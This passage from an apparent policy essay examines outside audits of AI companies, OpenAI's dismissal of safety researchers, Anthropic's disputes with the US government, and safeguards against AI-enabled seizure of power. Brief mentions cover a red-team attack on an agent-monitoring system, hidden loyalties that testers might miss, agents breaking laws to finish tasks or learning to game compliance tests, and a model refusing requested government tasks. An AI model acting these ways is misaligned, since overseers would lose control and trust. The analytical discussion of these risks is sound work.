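Even an auditor with complete freedom could miss the danger. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says evaluators may learn little from tests about how a model behaves in other settings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism comes from the investigators'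 own report.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

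The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

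Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. A company may dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too helpful to that evaluator. An independent reviewer who could read the messages and publish a conclusion would settle more than further statements from either side.

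Whoever is right, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about sharing information will be careful about what to tell the next evaluator. OpenAI's new terms add to the risk. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Under its terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

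OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. That keeps readers from assuming Apollo found nothing, but does little for an employee who wants to remain anonymous.

### Could limited audits grow into something better?

A limited audit can find problems that a company missed. METR lists among its work a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could fix these even if the public never read the details. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one of the company's reasons for inviting outsiders.

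Evaluators also learn from early access what to ask for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders often receive too little access, information and time for rigorous work, and that Europe's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. They proposed a common way to describe levels of access, which a regulator could use to write a more precise rule. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Publication would show the next evaluator what to negotiate for and legislators what companies do not grant voluntarily.

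A limited pilot can also become permanent, because a company that can point to four outside assessors may face less pressure to accept a fifth with real power. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models. If OpenAI widens access after an unfavourable report, that will be good evidence that the arrangement is growing, but if only evaluators with nothing unwelcome to report get wider access, the pilot will have served mainly to select them.

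### What made some checks effective

The clearest changes came where someone outside the organisation already had legal power over the decision. The attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court over its restructuring, and OpenAI kept its non-profit in control. Oakland's council used its power to refuse face recognition. The consultations changed the wording of a few principles, but the participants had no power to stop a release.

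OpenAI's directors had legal power in 2023 but still lost, because almost everyone whose cooperation they needed took the other side. Oakland's commission could demand documents but had no staff to pursue them. Besides legal power, a check needs its own staff and money, and allies who will support it even when they could lose from its decisions. The employees who brought Altman back had the unity and leverage the directors lacked, but they also had shares to sell, and people with such interests may not use their power to stop a decision for the public's benefit.

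Publicity sometimes made up for a lack of legal power. Axon's advisers voted against its Taser drone, but the company paused it only after nine of them resigned publicly. The effect of METR's study of Anthropic is harder to judge. thezvi quotes a METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, who thought the study showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Five days after the study was published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had already been preparing its own report, so the study may not have hastened the announcement.

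Transluce, an auditor, will give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. These include findings on models used only inside the company. But Transluce cannot tell the public its findings on those internal models, so outsiders might never know if the committee ignored a serious warning about one of them. OpenAI could reduce this problem without revealing technical secrets by requiring the committee to publish how many serious warnings it received and what it decided about each.

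## Can governments check AI companies without abusing the power themselves?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence OpenAI's restructuring because the law gave them power over it. A government can use the same kind of power to punish a company for disagreeing with it. The US government took two actions against Anthropic in 2026 that show how quickly a government can turn on a company. A company can also far outgrow its government, as the East India Company did.

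### How a trading company came to rule

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed their East India Company to raise troops, coin money, run courts and make war on non-Christian rulers. For its first century and a half, the company was mainly a trader with a few fortified ports.

That changed in Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. In 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated Bengal's ruler at Plassey after secretly agreeing to put one of the ruler's generals on the throne. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for a larger army, which conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century the company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

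The company had influence in London too. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had secretly spent large sums to protect its charter. Parliament authorized a rival company in 1698, but the old company bought a large block of its shares and the two merged in 1709, so competition did not solve the problem. Later, many members of Parliament owned shares, and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats. From 1767 the company also paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a reason to protect its income.

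Parliament gained more control over the East India Company when the company ran out of money. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million, and a new law created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their political and military correspondence. Ten years later Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed putting seven commissioners in charge of the company and of appointments to its lucrative jobs in India. Opponents warned that Fox's party could use those jobs to keep itself in power. George III helped to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, then dismissed the government.

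Under William Pitt's India Act of 1784, ministers could overrule the East India Company's political and military decisions, but the directors kept control of its trade and most of the appointments. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. The British government took over its territory in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

Parliament took 85 years after its first serious law on the East India Company to remove the company from government. The people of India still had no vote on who ruled them, and government control of a company helps only the people that government answers to.

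Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no armies or territory, and the police can easily reach their offices and computers. An American official can shut down an AI model in an afternoon, whereas ministers in London waited months for a letter from Calcutta.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those terms, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to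 $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In his view, that would have given the company a role in military operations.

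The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. One threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
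- On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.
- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
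- On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
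| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, because it had trained Claude not to perform some tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation and the wider bans unlawful | The judges voted 2 to 1 to let the Pentagon exclude Claude |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority of the appeals court held that the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive.

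The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording cannot explain why. Lin noted that the government's only written rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the government's disagreement with Anthropic had become public. The government had also retreated from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into models the Pentagon was already using.

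Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, gave more weight to what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". According to the majority, restrictions Anthropic trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

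The majority's concern is reasonable in principle. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but it could train the next one differently, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments on secret loyalties suggest that testers might not notice. But the same is true of every AI supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company. If public criticism is enough to lose the Pentagon's trust, other suppliers will learn not to criticize publicly.

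The size of the penalty also matters. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Under it, a firm that made boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin found that section 3252 did not authorize such a boycott. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation.

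Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court steps in, defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can use it for other work.

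### The order that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, during the lawsuits, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

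National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials acted on a warning from Amazon's chief executive that a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops rival models.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. But the government may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.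 Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed in the models.

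Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out a licensing system for AI. Yet by the end of the month his commerce secretary was approving a model, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions like these can add up to rules that nobody has debated in public.

The government may still have been right to act. Officials who believed that criminals could use Fable to attack banks could hardly spend a year consulting the public. But an emergency order can include published reasons, an expiry date and a quick appeal, and this one apparently had none of them, so the public can't tell whether the government stopped a serious danger, overreacted to a minor one, or put pressure on a company that was suing it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

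### How governments erode democracy legally

Both actions relied on laws that earlier governments had passed for other purposes, and those governments could not choose who would use the laws later. Congress was worried about attacks through foreign-made technology when it passed section 3252. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, thought Congress had similar threats in mind when it passed the other law in 2018.

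Modern leaders who want to escape democratic control often use the law rather than military force, a practice scholars call autocratic legalism. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won just over half of the vote but two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which was enough to rewrite the constitution. It then lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed more than 200 of them at once. The European Union's highest court ruled the change unlawful in November 2012, but by then the government had already filled many of the posts.

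### A model of safeguards in the wrong hands

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how AI could make this kind of erosion easier. The leader in the model inherits an AI system that a well-meaning government built with careful rules and records, unlike Forethought's head of state, who openly demands loyal machines.

The model has three stages:

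1. A government sets up slow-changing safeguards, such as courts and independent reviewers.
2. Under pressure to save money, agencies decide how many decisions to pass through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review.
3. A new government takes over. It may be democratic, or it may want to escape democratic control.

Peterson divides the actions a government might take into clearly permitted, clearly forbidden and contested ones. The review passes or flags each proposal. An honest official wants to know whether a proposal is lawful, but a dishonest one can keep rewriting a contested proposal until it passes.

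Suppose a president wants the tax agency to harass charities that criticise him. His staff propose auditing charities that joined protests, and the system flags the plan. They try forty more versions, and one passes. It selects charities that have recently changed their stated purpose and received money from abroad, a group that includes most of the critics. If other agencies screen plans by the same criteria, the wording may work there too, and the staff never have to win over reluctant civil servants.

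Agencies have a practical reason to standardise. Suppose an agency's staff can check 50,000 cases a year by hand. They can check half the cases if its AI system handles 100,000 a year, but only 5% if it handles a million. The agency then needs fixed rules to settle most of the doubtful cases automatically.

### Why more rules can first lower and then raise the risk

Peterson calculates the chance that a hostile leader finds a damaging action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter:

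*p* = 1 − exp(−(*b* + *k* × *x* × *s*))

Here *x* is the share of decisions that go through the AI-assisted process, and *s* is how standardised the process is, from 0 to 1. The risk without the process is *b*, and *k* measures how easily insiders can exploit the process. Safeguards lower both *b* and *k*, for example by limiting how many versions officials can submit, keeping reviewers separate from the people who carry out policy, and reversing abuses quickly.

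Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.05, *k* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.6, and that citizens will accept at most a 20% chance of this kind of abuse under a hostile leader. The process would exceed that limit once it handled more than about 48% of decisions. Safeguards that halved *k* would raise that share to about 96%. Because the risk depends on the total share, a series of expansions could exceed the limit even if none of them looked dangerous on its own.

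Standardisation also has a benefit. Clear rules and records make it harder to get away with plainly forbidden actions. In the same illustration, suppose that the process handles 80% of decisions and that open abuse has a 40% chance of success with no standardisation, falling quickly as rules and records improve:

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
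|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | under 1% | 41% | 41% |

The first rules remove most of the open abuse, so the total risk falls. Later rules have little open abuse left to prevent, but each one still makes the review more predictable to anyone trying to evade it. In this example, the risk is lowest when *s* is about 0.3.

When Peterson separates the two parts of the reform, better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk, while more predictable rules for insiders always increase it. The turning point appears only because agencies usually introduce both together, so it isn't a reason for governments to keep fewer records.

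A later government may also leave much of the system in place, because by then many services depend on it and rebuilding it is expensive. The government makes the cheapest repairs and stops when the next one costs more than it seems to be worth, which may leave the risk above the threshold. Under the formula, the political benefit of repair grows as the work goes on, although Peterson writes that it shrinks. In the illustration, with good records already in place, cutting *s* from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by nearly 4. Rising costs or lost efficiency must therefore explain why the repairs remain incomplete.

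The model contains no data. Peterson assumes that insiders learn the system's weak points faster than outside overseers do and, in the main version, that better rules do not settle many contested questions. If clearer rules reduced the number of contested questions quickly enough, the turning point could disappear. Peterson also assumes that the chance of abuse at each decision point is independent of the others, although a trick that works in one agency may well work in another.

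Peterson proposes tests of the model that nobody has yet carried out. If the model is right, then after a change of government, disputed actions that pass official review will be more common in agencies that use standardised AI widely, especially where insiders can try many versions quickly. After a crisis, agencies will undo only part of their expansion. Until these predictions are tested, the model is a reason for caution about a particular kind of system, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

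### The case for trusting elected government

People who side with the Pentagon can point out that voters can dismiss a president but not Amodei. As *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* explains, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued to the appeals court that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

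The East India Company strengthens this case by showing what can happen when a government lets a company make its own decisions about force. A company's principles can also change with its chief executive. If Americans want to forbid mass surveillance by AI, Congress can do so for every supplier and every president, whereas a clause in Anthropic's contract binds only the Pentagon's use of Claude. Even that protection is weak, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models and has no technical means to enforce the terms.

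This answer works best when the law is up to date and the government obeys it. "All lawful uses" offers little protection if Congress has not yet considered what AI can do. Elections are also a poor remedy for surveillance that a government could use against its opponents before the next vote. The argument for military control also doesn't require the government to stop an army supplier's accountants from using Claude.

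### The case for trusting dispersed private control

The best argument for trusting private companies more than the government is that several companies, each able to refuse, make it harder for one leader to get everything he wants. It does not require executives to be wise. A company's refusal can also alert the public, as Amodei's did. If the government can ruin a company for refusing, it gains some of the control that a single national AI project would give it, without having to build one. Henderson described the contractor's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

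Many outside Anthropic share the concern. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

But a company's refusal protects the public only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Companies compete for contracts, so the least scrupulous may win. They can also refuse for bad reasons, such as to get a higher price or avoid an inspection.

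The two sides agree on more than it seems. Lin agreed that the Pentagon can buy from whomever it likes, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. They still disagree about how much the government must prove before it penalises a particular company, and how far judges should trust it when it cites national security. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's ban, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. Almost any powerful AI model can now raise a question of national security, so if judges usually defer to the government on such questions, companies will have little protection in the cases that matter most.

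## Which safeguards are hardest to capture?

The safeguards hardest to capture let people act without the permission of the company or government they are checking. For example, an engineer who can take evidence of fraud to court does not need a regulator's approval. A panel that approves military orders can be easier to capture, because it may be no more independent than the person who appoints it.

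Leaders can also abolish a safeguard instead of capturing it, and 80,000 Hours warns that they might do so once it becomes inconvenient. Forethought replies that many potential coup plotters are opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy. Leaders also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that imposes little burden, and they may need someone else's agreement, for example to change the terms of a contract with an AI supplier.

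| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Who could capture it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several parties | Seizure | Whoever appoints the approvers | Nobody ever refuses |
| Law-following AI | Seizure | Whoever interprets or rewrites the law | Secret legal opinions |
| Shared access to strong models | Seizure | The developer that picks the recipients | Critics and rivals lose access |
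| Several suppliers | Seizure | A company on which all the suppliers depend | Rival products share one underlying model |
| Inspection for hidden loyalties | Seizure | The developer under inspection | Inspectors cannot see the training data |
| Antitrust and separation of layers | Captured rules | Merging companies and friendly officials | Exemptions multiply |
| Public computing | Captured rules | Donors of equipment, or ministers | Critical researchers lose computing time |
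| Broad ownership of AI capital | Lost leverage | Fund managers or the government | Payments change without the owners' consent |
| Expiry dates | Seizure and captured rules | Whoever benefits from renewal or expiry | Renewals pass without hearings |
| Protected whistleblowers | Seizure and captured rules | Employers, or the office that receives reports | Reports stop after a dismissal |
| Funded opponents | Captured rules | Whoever controls their budget | They stop appealing |

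### Requiring several people to agree

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Major orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. The AI systems could enforce these rules by ignoring any major order without enough digital signatures.

Suppose that each official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful one, and that they decide independently:

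| Approvals needed | Illegal order passes | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Three out of five | 6% | 1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring a majority of the five approvers is better than relying on a single official in both respects, while requiring unanimity would often paralyse the army. But if a president replaces three of them with loyalists, the majority rule no longer constrains the president. Different institutions should therefore choose the approvers, and the same rule should cover anyone who can change the machines' software.

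In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The article suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and where the weapons can operate. Congress could put such limits into a statute, which a president could not repeal alone.

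### AI that puts the law above its operator

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an AI agent might treat the law. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. A law-following AI also serves its boss, but refuses illegal orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a person under civil rights law, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. They therefore want governments to test whether AI agents obey the law before giving them sensitive jobs. Courts could also cancel official decisions that came from an AI agent that follows illegal orders.

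Current AI agents are far from reliable enough. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six of them, including agents built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on websites that prohibited automated copying. With neutral instructions, they obeyed the prohibition less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tended to put their task ahead of the law. Copying a website is much less serious than helping with a coup, but even the models that refused Hall's openly authoritarian requests usually carried out requests that looked routine, as a government employee's normally would.

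Adding a rule to an agent's instructions may not be enough to make the agent follow it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies and found that specifying a penalty could make an agent more willing to break a rule, because the agent then weighed the penalty against the benefit. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it an open question whether developers can build agents that treat the law as a duty, and warns that agents may learn to game any test of this.

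Even an AI system that always obeys the law needs someone to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the system could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many legal questions about presidential power never reach a court, and the US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, the president could authorise almost anything, but if they could reject them, machines would be overruling an elected leader.

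Judges could also become too powerful, since one ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country hear such cases. This would make the interpretation of the law harder to capture, but it would not help if a government rewrote the law. In Hungary, law-following AI would have carried out Orbán's forced retirement of judges until a court ruled against it. Law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a sudden illegal coup than against the slow, legal abuse that Peterson models.

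### Sharing strong models without giving everyone a weapon

Forethought wants developers to give different people access to different AI abilities. Those who protect critical computer systems would get the strongest hacking abilities first. Employees and auditors would both have access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could secretly use it to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Strategic advice would go to the public where possible, and otherwise at least to all the main political parties. Weapons design would stay within government, supervised by several bodies.

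Wider access lowers the risk of a coup but can raise the risk of misuse. If each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 2% chance a year of letting criminals steal it, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 18% with ten holders and 64% with fifty. Protection against a coup depends more on who the holders are than on how many there are. Ten organisations that would oppose one another's attempts to seize power may provide more protection than fifty allies, with less risk of theft.

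*The coup that arrived early* objects that Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, still leaves a small coalition in control of abilities that could help with a coup. Partners that a developer chooses also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. An opposition party or a rival developer would be a more useful check, if it could keep the model secure.

Evaluators need access to models too, and they may come to depend on the government for it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that outside evaluators have begun to orient their work towards national security bodies. This may give them better methods and more access, but it could also make them reluctant to report misuse of AI by the government.

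### Several suppliers, and inspectors who can see the training

An army that buys AI from several developers does not depend on the honesty of any one of them, and each developer's systems can monitor the others'. The protection is weaker than it looks if the suppliers trained their systems on the outputs of the same model or run them in the same company's data centres. Contracts can require suppliers to disclose such links. Using several suppliers would also require the army to vet more companies and make more systems work together, and it would give foreign spies more targets.

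The buyer can also undermine this safeguard. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic left it with one fewer supplier and gave the others a reason to comply. A requirement to keep at least three independent suppliers would limit this pressure, because the government would have to replace any company it expelled.

Inspectors also need to see how a developer made its model, since checks of training data did better than questioning the model from outside in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the code and a record of every change to it. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work, so that a plotter would still need accomplices.

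Developers can also make a digital fingerprint of a finished model, which is a short code produced from the model's billions of numbers by a standard calculation. Changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the code. If several organisations keep a copy of the code, any of them with access to the model can check whether anyone has altered it. The fingerprint cannot show that the model was trustworthy to begin with, so it is useful only together with an inspection of the training. As METR's experience with redactions showed, inspectors also need the freedom to publish what they find.

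### Keeping markets and computing power open

Antitrust authorities can block mergers or break up companies, and legislators can require the layers of the AI industry to be kept separate, for instance by forbidding a cloud company from owning an AI developer. The cloud company would then have no reason to give that developer's rivals worse service. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act focus mainly on particular uses of AI and too little on control of the underlying infrastructure. Separating the layers would address that gap, but it would also prevent some useful cooperation, such as designing chips and models together.

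Rules like this can protect the public for decades and still fail once officials no longer want them. In 1984 an antitrust settlement separated the American telephone company AT&T from its local networks, which became seven regional companies. By the end of 2006 one of the seven had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 restrained the monopoly power of electricity companies and stopped them from giving company money to political campaigns. *Power Play* describes how the Act's repeal in 2005 legalised direct contributions in 30 states.

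Public computing capacity would give universities, auditors and small developers an alternative to the companies' machines. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* recommends it as a way to make researchers less dependent on the industry they study. A public centre would not need as much computing power as the largest developers, because testing a model takes much less than training one, but it would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia.

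The centre could also become dependent on its donors. When the United States began a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that contributed computing power or equipment. Donations can supplement a small budget, but researchers may hesitate to criticise a donor that can stop giving. A government could put similar pressure on researchers who criticise it. Legislators could reduce both risks by funding the centre for several years at a time and choosing among qualified projects by lottery, though this would sometimes exclude the best project.

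### Spreading ownership

Shares in AI companies could replace some lost wages, but people may not keep them. Starting in 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply, and others handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Managers gained control of many of the companies.

A public fund prevents people from selling their stake, but politicians can still cut the payments. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's oil fund since 1976, but it does not guarantee the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 oil revenue had fallen and the state had a large deficit, so Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, but the capital remained intact. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to make the cut.

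Shares that people could vote but not sell would avoid both problems, although owners could not turn them into cash in an emergency. These shares would also face Olson's free-rider problem. If 300 million people equally shared a 10% stake in a company worth $5 trillion, each person's portion would be worth about $1,700, too little to justify studying the company's decisions. Owners could elect trustees to vote for them, but companies and governments would then try to influence the trustees.

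### Expiry dates for powers and exemptions

An expiry date forces legislators to vote if they want to keep a law. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government broad powers to collect business records, with an expiry date. Congress renewed them several times while the public knew little about how the government was using them. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The expiry date helped only after people knew this. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

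Safeguards can expire too. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law that let independent prosecutors investigate presidents and other senior officials. Congress let it lapse in 1999, after prosecutors had investigated presidents of both parties. If a rule on AI testing had an expiry date, companies could end it just by blocking its renewal. Expiry dates are more useful for emergency powers, such as the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, and for favours to companies, such as an antitrust exemption. Inspection rights and whistleblower protections should stay in force until legislators vote to remove them.

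### Paying people to object

Electricity regulators in the United States set prices after hearings in which companies present evidence about their costs. Few households can afford to take part, so many states pay for a consumer advocate, an office with its own lawyers and experts that represents customers at hearings and in court. Stein calls these offices proxy advocates because they act for people who cannot represent themselves. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 states that created one in the 25 years from 1970.

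*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) found that regulators in states with a consumer advocate allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. This came to $7.9 million for the average company, or 3.7% of its operating income. The study allowed for other differences between states, but states did not create advocates at random. Households also had lower prices relative to other customers, so some of their gain may have come at the expense of businesses. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a funded opponent can change regulators' decisions.

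Politicians sometimes create consumer advocate offices to bind their successors. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic state governments were more likely to set one up when they were less sure of re-election. A government that expects to lose power may therefore be the most willing to accept safeguards on AI.

A consumer advocate's independence depends on who funds it and who appoints its head. According to NCEP (2022), a council of state electricity officials, some advocates get money from the state budget and others from a charge on utility companies. A governor, a legislature or an attorney general may choose the head. In Ohio, a mandatory fee on the companies funds the advocate, which estimates that it saves consumers $29 for every dollar it spends, according to the energy research organisation RMI. Wisconsin's advocate, now a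 private non-profit, can receive up to $900,000 a year from the companies, but only if the state's regulator authorises it, so the advocate may have to oppose the body that approves part of its budget.

Paying everyone who objects does not solve the problem. Ontario reimburses groups that take part in its energy hearings, and paid them $5.25 million in the year to March 2015. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* reports that the most active groups were mainly large energy buyers, power producers, landlords, environmental groups and advocates for vulnerable customers. Groups representing households received a minority of the money.

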